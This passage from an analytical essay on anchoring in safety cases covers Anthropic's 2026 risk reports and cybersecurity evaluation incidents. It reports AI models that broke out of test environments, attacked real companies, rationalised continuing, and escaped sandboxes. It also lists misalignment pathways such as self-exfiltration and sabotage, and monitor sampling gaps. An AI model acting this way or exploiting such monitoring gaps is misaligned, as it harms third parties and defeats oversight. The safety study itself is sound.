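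They withdrew the assumption that oversight works equally well on people and AI, because it contained nothing anyone could measure. They replaced it with a description of an opponent that codes at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, knows the whole review process and can split an attack across many changes. RobotCorp would plant such attacks in its code and measure the share that its checks caught. The change made four of the ten defeaters about oversight irrelevant, because the argument no longer required a human reviewer to outwit the AI.

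The new argument was still only a plan, because the team had not gathered evidence for the new controls or set a value for the share of attacks they must catch. The team also assumed that the different checks would not all fail for the same reason, which has not yet been shown. It therefore changed the question from whether RobotCorp should deploy the agent to whether it should pay for more safety work. A comparison with official British guidance on human insiders then showed that the plan left out some threats, such as an AI that manipulates employees or helps an outside attacker.

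### Keeping a record of doubts

DeepMind lists defeaters, or doubts about its safety case, but identifying a doubt does not settle what to do about it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, June 2026) proposes a standard form for recording each defeater. The form covers the challenged claim, the assumptions behind the challenge, its severity, the events that could trigger it, the response and the remaining risk. For DeepMind's oversight assumption, a trigger might be engineers starting to approve more AI-written code than they can read.

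Gohar and colleagues based the card on 46 papers and tried it on a drone and a molecular program, which computes with DNA. In the drone example, the safety case treated several sensors as backups for one another. Filling in the card showed that badly calibrated sensors could all make the same errors. The researchers have not yet tested the cards with users or applied them in detail to a frontier AI system. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records many minor doubts to look thorough but leaves out the serious ones.

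## Anthropic's risk reports of February and August 2026

Readers of DeepMind's safety case could not tell whether the company had used it to make a decision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ties its assessments to a decision more openly. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risk, it publishes a report every few months that rates several risks in words such as "very low". In February 2026, the first report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), judged the risks low enough for the company's work so far to pass a "societal cost-benefit test".

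Anthropic published the second report, *Risk Report* (2026), in August. By then it had raised three of its four ratings from "very low" to "low".

### What the ratings mean

A safety case usually covers one system, but these reports cover all of Anthropic's models, including those that only its staff use. Their ratings describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place.

| Danger | February | August |
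|---|---|---|
| An AI sabotages an organisation that relies on it | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| AI speeds up research dangerously fast | Very low | Low |
| Small groups make known chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible (Anthropic later changed this to low) | Low |
| Better-resourced groups make new and far worse weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

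For each danger, Anthropic considers how much its own models add to the risk from other developers, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and practices. The second is the better guide to a worst case, since a company's own contribution can look small simply because its competitors are equally dangerous.

The labels "very low", "low" and "medium" do not come with probabilities, and Zvi Mowshowitz, reviewing the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted that they have any strict definition. The February report is more exact about severity. For sabotage, it concentrates on scenarios that would raise the chance of a global catastrophe by at least half, for example from 2% to 3%. It illustrates likelihood with two cases. Such harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people reviewed everything closely. It would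 be "highly plausible" if models did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, depending on their goals and how well people monitored them. By August, Claude was writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products, so the company had moved some way from the first case towards the second.

The August report does contain numbers for the risk from new kinds of weapon. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts one at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying the low ends gives 1 in 200,000 per group, and multiplying the high ends gives 1 in 500. With ten such groups, the range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold difference, which matches the lowest and highest overall estimates he cites. Mowshowitz thinks several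 of the inputs are too low, and that even 2% per decade would make this an extremely important risk.

A risk threshold can also change while keeping the same name, which makes the change easy to miss. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's threshold for new weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, and now applies to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

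### A survey of 16 staff

In February, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was far from able to fully automate research. Anthropic based this judgment partly on a survey of 16 of its staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious problems with this evidence.

The lowest answer staff could choose was "under 50%". Someone who meant 1% and someone who meant 45% would have ticked the same box, although only 1% fits a rating of "very low". METR also thought the wording might anchor the respondents. If the 50% figure was the anchor, it probably pulled answers up and made the model look more capable than it was. Anthropic could have tested for anchoring by giving half the staff a scale that started at "under 5%", but two groups of eight could have revealed only a very large effect.

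Anthropic then went back to five people who had first given higher answers. Following up only with people who gave high answers can lower the result even if nobody pressures them. Suppose that two of the five had misread the question and two of the 11 others had made the opposite mistake. Checking everyone would leave five high answers, because the corrections cancel out, but checking only the five would leave three.

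METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. In a sample of 16, each answer makes up about 6% of the total. Even if all 16 had answered no, up to 17% of similar staff could have disagreed, at 95% confidence (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05). The survey also recorded opinions about risk rather than measuring it directly. METR cited its earlier research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions, and recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer response options.

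METR's most important objection was that Anthropic's argument focused on full automation of research and missed the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before then. In most of the earlier cases, the omitted scenario was more extreme than the stated worst case. Here it was less extreme but could also lead to disaster, while the condition Anthropic chose was easy to rule out because it was so extreme.

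With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the "very low" rating. It accepted the rating because its own tests indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do such research, and because nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. The second reason is weaker, since a company could automate some of its work without announcing it. But METR also saw non-public material from Anthropic.

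By August, the omitted scenario had become central. Anthropic's early-warning threshold is now AI progress at twice the pace it had before AI helped. The company said that Claude had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It treats a doubling as a warning of a runaway process with an "effective scaleup" of between 1,000 and 10 billion times within a year. That worst case is clearly severe enough, but it is hard to tell how close it is.

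Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident than before because the most concrete tasks it used to test models had become too easy to measure further improvement. A newer test measures how often a model can find the cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2, which Anthropic uses only internally, scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5, the most capable model it offered to customers. Anthropic thinks a score of 85% would indicate that a model could replace its research staff.

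In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The disagreement is hard to settle because the threshold depends on how fast research would have gone without AI, which nobody can observe.

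### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic runs filters on its more capable models to block help with biological weapons. In its February rating for known weapons, Anthropic assumed that these filters covered the traffic that mattered. But the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors test and rate Claude's answers from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people used the platforms in that time and had around 133 million exchanges with the models, according to The Next Web.

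A software flag intended for internal use had turned off both the filters and the logging, so nobody received a record of what the filters would have caught. The invented company with the misuse filter knew about its uncovered route but underestimated how many attackers would take it, whereas Anthropic did not know that it had a route that its filters did not cover. Anthropic now says that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

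Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker. Anthropic acknowledges that before April 2026, someone planning an attack could probably have got a job with a vendor, for instance as a red-teamer.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search for harmful biological content in everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have had either a harmless or a harmful purpose, but no clearly concerning misuse.

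This is fairly good evidence about the 62, but weaker evidence about red-teaming, where Anthropic says an attacker could have hidden. Finding no misuse in a random sample of 30 is still consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 35 cases among the 378. The search also depended on Sonnet 5 recognising dangerous questions that were phrased innocently.

Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's security findings, explains Anthropic's reasoning that useful help with a weapon would take weeks of sustained interaction. But short conversations can also add up, and the figures imply an average of 2,660 exchanges per contractor. Mowshowitz adds that an attacker stuck on one step might need only one good answer.

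Anthropic changed its February rating from "very low" to "low", mainly because the discovery suggested "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us" and less because of anything the contractors had done. A second incident supports that inference. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. For about two weeks, the key had given them access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of finding out.

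The original rating contained an inherited assumption, but there is little reason to blame anchoring. Anthropic lacked a fact, and the fault that created the danger had also removed the records that could have revealed it. Sending a forbidden question from a contractor's account would probably still have exposed the gap, much as looking inside the Nimrod's dry bay would have shown that it had no fire-fighting equipment.

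### The claim that eight pathways are enough

The August section on misalignment concerns models that act on aims or reasoning their developers would find unacceptable. It has a more formal structure than the February version. Anthropic divides the expected catastrophic harm into three parts:

total risk = risk through eight listed pathways + risk through any other pathway + risk from misalignment that someone caused on purpose

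The eight risk pathways are:

1. doing safety research badly on purpose, across many tasks
2. undermining particular pieces of safety research
3. hiding weaknesses in code for future misaligned models to use
4. corrupting the training data of future models
5. escaping with a copy of its own parameters and operating independently
6. running unauthorised copies inside Anthropic
7. undermining research at other AI developers
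8. undermining decisions in major governments

Claims 1 to 6 in Anthropic's argument concern these pathways. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic considers how likely it is, how much harm it would do, and how much of that harm the safeguards would fail to stop. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at concealing what they do. If that is true, the lack of any sign of a serious hidden problem is real evidence that there isn't one. Anthropic acknowledges that many of the other claims would also fail if Claim 1 were false.

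Claim 7 is that the list of pathways is sufficient, so little risk remains outside it. Anthropic argues that it thought hard about how misalignment could cause a catastrophe, that these pathways cover the possibilities it could identify, and that it has grounds for considering each one unlikely or controllable. Elsewhere it draws conclusions about a danger as a whole from its most direct form. For example, when it assesses irreversible harm from its internal use of AI, it narrows the question to pathways 5 and 6, argues that it would detect and stop both, and relies on Claim 7 to set aside other routes.

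Mowshowitz considers the list useful but rejects this use of it. Anthropic designed its defences with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence of how well they would work against one it did not anticipate. He compares the pathways to a test set in machine learning, which measures real ability only if the developer has kept it separate from the training data.

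As an invented example, suppose that the listed pathways carry 90 units of risk before any safeguards and all the others carry 10. If safeguards remove 95% of the listed risk but only half of the rest, 4.5 units remain on the listed pathways and 5 on the others. More than half of the remaining risk then comes from scenarios that nobody has analysed, and that share grows if safeguards improve against the listed pathways alone.

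Anthropic can reply that some of its safeguards apply beyond the eight pathways. Its monitoring system, for example, looks for deception, sabotage and attempts to avoid observation. But the monitor that reads both prompts and answers samples 25% of potentially consequential actions by the most common coding agents and only 0.2% of other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At the 0.2% rate, an action would have to happen about 1,500 times to have a 95% chance of being sampled at least once (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

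Mowshowitz reads the threat model as also leaving out honest mistakes. In February, Anthropic had included "innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations" as a possible cause of catastrophe. The August report lists an incident of this kind among its safety failures. An employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster, and old instructions caused it to start further agents with their permission checks switched off. One of them deleted a large number of jobs. None of these agents was monitored, and staff found out only because of the damage. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. The incident was far from catastrophic, but like the coding accident that DeepMind's reviewers imagined, it shows that an AI can do damage without intending to or hiding anything.

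Mowshowitz has more sympathy for such lists when the danger is a weapon, because building a weapon involves a fairly fixed set of steps. But the filter gap arose in a weapons assessment. Assessors may know the steps an attacker must take without knowing where the attacker can get help.

### How large a step uncertainty deserves

Anthropic raised the misalignment rating to "low" after AI models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and said it had raised the rating to allow for uncertainty.

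An allowance of this kind has a natural size. Let r be the risk if the safety argument is sound, p the probability that the argument is wrong in some important way, and R the risk in that case. Then

total risk = (1 − p) × r + p × R

In the table, r is 1 in 100,000.

| Chance the argument is wrong (p) | Risk if it is wrong (R) | Total risk | Increase over r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 50,000 | 2 times |
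| 5% | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 17,000 | 6 times |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 9,100 | 11 times |
| 5% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 2,000 | 51 times |
| 20% | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 500 | 201 times |

When r is small, the total depends mostly on p and R. Making the argument more detailed may reduce r, but this barely lowers the total unless it also makes the argument less likely to be wrong.

The February report offers a rough check on p. Within months, one of its four ratings turned out to rest on a false assumption. If each rating had a 1% chance of such an error, the chance of finding at least one among four would be about 4%. Four ratings are too few for a proper estimate, and Anthropic searched for errors more in some places than others, but 1% looks too low. The same episode is mildly reassuring about R, because Anthropic found no clear misuse when it searched, even though the assumption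 had failed completely.

Anthropic's one-step increase could not have come from a calculation like this, because neither label stands for a number and so the distance between them has no defined size. The increase resembles the 30% margin in the capital rule for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which stayed the same however large the uncertainty was.

Mowshowitz thinks the uncertainty alone would justify "low", even for someone who accepted nearly all of Anthropic's claims. He also notes that Claim 8 rates the risk from deliberately caused misalignment as "low". That risk is one of the three parts of the total, and the total cannot be smaller than any of its parts, so it cannot be "very low" unless "low" means different things in different places. He leans towards "medium" himself, though he does not derive that rating from numbers either.

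The starting rating of "very low" dated from October 2025, when *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from that summer's models "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic used almost the same words in February 2026 for the more capable Opus 4.6. In April, it reported that Mythos Preview was willing to take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and that earlier versions had in rare cases tried to hide what they were doing, but it did not think this implied a significantly higher risk. The summary of its document on Mythos 5 originally said "low", but on 25 June Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" to match the main text. Seven weeks later, it raised the rating to "low".

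Anchoring would keep a label the same through several generations of models, then move it by the smallest available amount. The same pattern would appear if safeguards had improved about as fast as the models. The final change may also have been a compromise, because senior people at Anthropic argued both for and against it.

### Who checked the August rating

The evidence of that dispute comes from a review that Mythos 5 wrote and Anthropic published. Anthropic gave a copy of the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft report misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily concealed anything the company knew. The model took 24 minutes. It began its review by pointing out the conflict of interest in having a Claude model assess a report on Claude models.

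The review called the misalignment section candid and largely faithful, but made three criticisms. It described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also removed every detail of an incident that the review considered among the most informative about the model's alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two deserved more detail than it had time to add.

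The model's criticisms are more useful than its praise because Anthropic can check a specific complaint against its records, whoever makes it. The praise depends on the honesty of the model under assessment, so it provides almost no evidence if Claim 1 is false. A second copy of the same model would not help either, because it would share the first one's flaws, just as another generator in the basement at Fukushima Daiichi would have flooded with the rest.

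Outside reviewers are more independent but often see less. METR had reviewed Anthropic's earlier sabotage reports, and its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Opus 4.6, found the evidence generally clear, though some places needed more analysis. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, could request an outside review of the August report but had not done so when the report came out.

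METR later reviewed two sections on very different terms. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the November review of automated research, METR received extensive non-public data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. This access let METR question whether Anthropic's models were still below the early-warning threshold, as well as whether the written argument was coherent.

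## AI models that reached real systems during tests in 2026

Anthropic raised its misalignment rating in August partly because its models had broken into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. In these "capture-the-flag" exercises, a model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a piece of secret information, the flag. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, and four models broke into real organisations' systems while looking for the flag.

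### The assumption that the tests were isolated

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames the open connection on a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments. Neither company knew the connection was open. Anthropic was also running the models without the filters that normally block hacking, because it wanted to measure everything they could do. Anthropic writes that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

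The tests explored how dangerous a model could be, but nobody had checked the inherited assumption that they were isolated from real systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The company had spent the spring tightening its security but had overlooked evaluations, especially those in other companies' environments.

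When the assumption of isolation failed, the models could reach real systems, and the false statement in their instructions gave them a reason to treat those systems as fake. The same mistake weakened both the isolation and the models' own restraint, which should be a further barrier when isolation fails.

Anthropic now asks testers to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims ("You do not have internet access"), because an instruction still applies if the environment is misconfigured. Testers should also check that the environment is isolated before every evaluation and confirm that the exercise can be solved, since models often look elsewhere when they cannot reach their target.

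### Three incidents, then a fourth

Anthropic began looking for such incidents after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had escaped from a test environment. It started its review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July, it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, and it published them on 30 July. By then it had reached two affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

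The search had missed some transcripts of tests with internet access. Anthropic found them in August while collecting material for METR, and they contained a fourth incident, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 9 September, covers all four.

| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target | Real, but part of the exercise |
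| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Simulated |
| Internal research model | Broke into an outside system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

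The early Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but a fault in the test software kept it running.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those, finding the same four incidents and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but finding four known cases is weak evidence that the search would catch others. A search that detected only half of all such incidents would still have a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴), and any incidents it missed might be harder to recognise than those four.

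### What the pre-release tests had left out

Anthropic's pre-release tests for misconduct had revealed milder forms of the same behaviour. For example, Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a simulated business after calling it unethical. But the tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as Mythos 5's.

Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that both mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted limits. Such a situation is plausible because test environments break. In two of the four incidents, the model looked elsewhere after losing its target. The designers had tested how models behave in a working exercise but had not considered that one might break down halfway.

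The tests also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. Anthropic had trained one version partly on tasks that reward a model for accepting that it cannot finish, and a second version without those tasks. The second version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs, and its results were close to those of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic chose it because staff found it much more usable. However, the small difference was poor evidence about behaviour that none of the tests measured, and Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving out those tasks was a mistake.

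### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had called the internet a simulation, which looked like an honest mistake given what Anthropic had told them. In September, it concluded that the models had two faults of their own, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the task continue) and recklessness (a willingness to cause harm in order to finish). Anthropic said it had been trying to disclose the incidents quickly and should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

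Much of the new evidence came from replays, in which researchers edited a transcript and let the model continue. When they added stronger signs of a real internet just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the share of replays in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went outside its test environment in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. If the main cause had been a false belief that the target wasn't real, weakening that belief should have made more difference.

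Mythos 5 gave up its original route only after it was told explicitly that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. A reminder of the task's limits stopped the model 90% of the time when it came right before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started.

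Opus 4.7 made a different error. It identified the company as real but treated the attack as authorized. More evidence that the company was real made no difference, but a notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which the model touched the company's systems from about 69% to 23%. A direct note from the operator reduced that share to zero.

When researchers replayed the moment when the internal research model recognised a real company, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. This undermines part of the July account, in which Anthropic had been encouraged that this model, the newest of the three, stopped at that point. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have a 57% chance of continuing for 100 actions (0.945¹⁰). If its decisions are closely related, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer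 to the truth.

These methods have weaknesses. The researchers replayed only parts of each run, so the model may have been continuing misconduct already in the transcript, and they relied heavily on other AI models to classify the results. Tools for examining a model's internal activity provided some evidence that Mythos 5 may have had doubts it did not express, but Anthropic considers that evidence inconclusive on its own.

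### Reading the evidence without the model's account

In another experiment, Anthropic collected the outputs that Mythos 5 had received from the systems it was using and showed them one at a time, without the earlier context, to fresh copies of the model. It asked the copies whether each output was evidence of a real or a simulated system, and they judged 79% to be evidence of a real one. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly made that judgment in only 1% of cases. It had treated the output as part of a simulation in 72% and had not addressed the question in the other 27%.

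The comparison is a little unfair to the original run, because the copies had to answer a question that Mythos 5 could ignore. A similar test of the internal research model is fairer, because it covered a period when that model was trying to work out whether the internet was real. Fresh copies read 66% of the evidence as real, compared with 31% in the original run.

The original models had also read that they had no internet access, and it was reasonable for them to give that statement some weight. Suppose an original model starts out 99% sure that it is in a simulation, and each output is four times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. After one output, a copy that started at 50% would be 80% sure that the system was real, but the original model would be only 4% sure. After five such independent outputs, however, the original model should be 91% sure.

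Mythos 5, by contrast, became less willing to admit that its actions might affect real systems as realistic evidence accumulated. Researchers paused its transcript at many points and asked whether they might. The share of answers admitting the possibility peaked at about 88% soon after the model decided to publish the package, and was near zero by the time it did. The outputs it saw were not fully independent evidence, since a good enough replica would make all of them look real, but that cannot explain the decline.

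This looks like anchoring on the original instructions, but the experiment does not isolate that cause. The fresh copies lacked the instructions, the model's plan and its record of harmful actions, and any of these could have biased the model's reading.

A test of Anthropic's monitoring system is a closer parallel to reviewing a safety case, because the monitor reads a model's reasoning alongside its actions. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during the incident, but about 50% when the reasoning was removed. The reasoning had led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Removing the reasoning does not always help, however, because the monitor would probably have missed the internal research model's attack if that model had not identified the harm in its reasoning.

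Both results support looking at the evidence before the author's account, much as DeepMind's outside reviewers recommended for estimates of residual risk. They do not prove that this would help human reviewers, because the judges were all AI models and only had to recognise a real computer system, a much narrower task than deciding whether a safety argument is sound. People may also need the author's account to understand technical evidence.

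### How severe the incidents were

Anthropic calls the incidents serious but thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. The filters on Anthropic's released models would have blocked the three incidents it tested. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned task, and Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence and no sign of other goals. It says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known faults can be, but it does not consider them a new kind of misalignment.

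To test newer models, Anthropic built simulated exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted limits. The table also includes simulated coding tasks that a model could finish only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the enclosed environment it runs in.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
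|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much better than Mythos 5, but that is a low standard. In the hacking exercise, both had higher rates of misconduct than the older Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Anthropic warns against ranking the models too precisely. The program that ran the exercises was trying to provoke misconduct, which probably raised the rates, and nobody knows how often similar conditions arise in real use. The newer models also acted harmfully only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

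The UK AI Security Institute gives such results more weight. In July, it discovered that Mythos 5 had attacked real people outside a test. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access in that test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with simulated tools. Mythos 5 often continued the attack in situations where, if asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. When its summary of earlier work included a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still continued in three of 25 runs.

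Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct in a simulation as important evidence even if the model says that nothing is real, because some models say the same in actual use. The newer Opus 5.5 did not attack at all, but they caution that this may be partly because it more often suspected an alignment test.

### OpenAI's incident and METR's investigations

OpenAI's models were also taking a cybersecurity test without their usual safeguards when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They had correctly worked out that Hugging Face held the solutions to the test. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that its production safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe.

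Anthropic's models went through a connection that someone had left open, whereas OpenAI's escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. Checking the configuration would have exposed Anthropic's problem but might not have revealed OpenAI's. To find such a flaw, testers have to treat the model as an attacker trying to break out of the test environment. Before an evaluation begins, Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access.

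METR spent six days on site investigating OpenAI's incident and published its findings on 26 August. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 AI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 took part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so the raw record of an incident may need checking.

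METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, which the two organisations can extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's staff may share confidential information with it. This access matters because the September explanation and the one it replaced are both Anthropic's accounts of its own models.

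## What the cases share and where they differ

The table sets the main cases side by side.

| Case | Starting point | What the stated worst case changed | Assumption it kept | What happened or came to light | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students' theses | The student's own predicted date | Added about two weeks | The plan for the work | 19 of 37 missed their worst-case date | Little thought about problems; anchoring possible |
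| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | A regional slump in the 1980s | House prices and interest rates | Borrowers default as they did before 1998 | Defaults were four to five times the prediction | Legal and political obstacles to updating the model |
| Fukushima Daiichi | A tide reading from 1960 | Details of known earthquakes | No large earthquake directly off Fukushima | Water reached about 15 metres | Local records until 2007, then scientific doubt and reluctance to build |
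| Nimrod | 30 years of service | Nothing, because nobody assessed the hazard properly | The duct was cold in flight | A fire killed 14 people | Careless work, commercial pressure and belief that the aircraft was safe |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | The model as released | The attacker retrains the model | Limited data and simple tools | The retrained model stayed below o3 on average | Limits of time and cost |
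| DeepMind's scheming safety case | A human employee | The model is hostile | Oversight works as well on AI as on staff | Reviewers found routes to harm that need little stealth | A simplification for a first attempt; anchoring possible |
| Anthropic's February weapons rating | Filtered traffic | The attackers' resources | The filters covered the traffic that mattered | 133 million exchanges had no filter | Missing knowledge |
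| Anthropic's hacking tests | A sealed test environment | The model runs without its usual filters | The environment was sealed | Models broke into real systems | A misunderstanding that nobody checked |

### A changed quantity in an unchanged structure

Assessors often varied a quantity but kept the same structure, which is the list of possible events and the ways they lead to harm. OFHEO varied house prices, and TEPCO varied the depths and angles of faults. In 2008 TEPCO changed the structure by assuming that one earthquake could happen in a different place, and its highest tsunami estimate nearly tripled.

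Assessors can easily change a quantity because it is already in the calculation. Changing the calculation's structure may require a new model or information that another department holds. This difference in effort could keep worst cases mild even if assessors had no psychological bias.

The pattern does not fit every case. The Nimrod team had no calculation to adjust, since it rated a hazard that nobody had analysed. OpenAI and DeepMind both deliberately changed the structure by assuming a capable attacker or a hostile model, and the gaps were in the details they left unchanged. METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked a less extreme scenario in its section on automated research. After 2008, TEPCO had a severe scenario and did not act on it, so a better search for scenarios would not have helped.

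### What each explanation predicts

If anchoring is responsible, a different starting value should produce a different worst case. The cleanest evidence for this still comes from experiments, including some with professionals. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes one in which estate agents valued a house after visiting it and reading a ten-page booklet about the house and its neighbours. The researchers changed only the listing price, by up to 11% in either direction. The listing price affected the agents' valuations, though they insisted it had not. Expertise and plenty of information therefore do not remove the effect.

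None of the organisations in the table ran such a comparison. The closest is the Onagawa nuclear plant, where a low first figure did not prevent large revisions, which counts against anchoring as the main cause at Fukushima. The Apollo programme fits anchoring better. According to *Top-Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2021), NASA's cost engineers first estimated $10 billion, then raised this to $13 billion after being told that they had wrongly assumed everything would work. The administration then raised the figure to $20 billion, and the programme kept to its budget. The engineers' adjustment was clearly too small, although they may also have kept it low because they feared Congress would refuse a higher figure.

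If incentives affect estimates, the estimates should shift with who pays or decides. Rail and road projects allow a rough test. According to Flyvbjerg and colleagues, rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, so their promoters gain by making them look cheap and popular, whereas highway agencies usually receive a block of money for roads. In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost 40% more than forecast on average and delivered 34% less benefit, while road projects cost 24% more and delivered 4% less. In a study of 234 rail and road projects, "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. But road building is also more common, which gives forecasters more chances to learn.

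European bank stress tests are closer to a safety case, because the banks run these official tests on their own models. Each test uses the loans a bank held several months before the scenario is published, so the bank cannot improve its result by changing its loans, but it can change its model. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests and found that the banks whose losses would have risen most under their old models made the changes that reduced losses most. An early draft of the paper, covering 50 banks, estimates that keeping the 2014 models would have raised losses by an average of 2.8% of the banks' main capital. For the 20 banks that gained most, the figure was 12%.

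They interpret this as strategic, and it probably is in part. But anchoring might also play a role, if banks that expected roughly the same losses as last time revised models that produced surprising results. Some banks' revisions increased their predicted losses, and the models as a group predicted losses about as well as before.

Among the earlier cases, BAE Systems' concealment of open hazards is the best evidence that incentives affect safety cases, because it is hard to explain as an honest error. The Space Shuttle estimates also fit this explanation, since managers estimated far lower risks than engineers did. But Apollo shows that managers do not always push risk estimates down.

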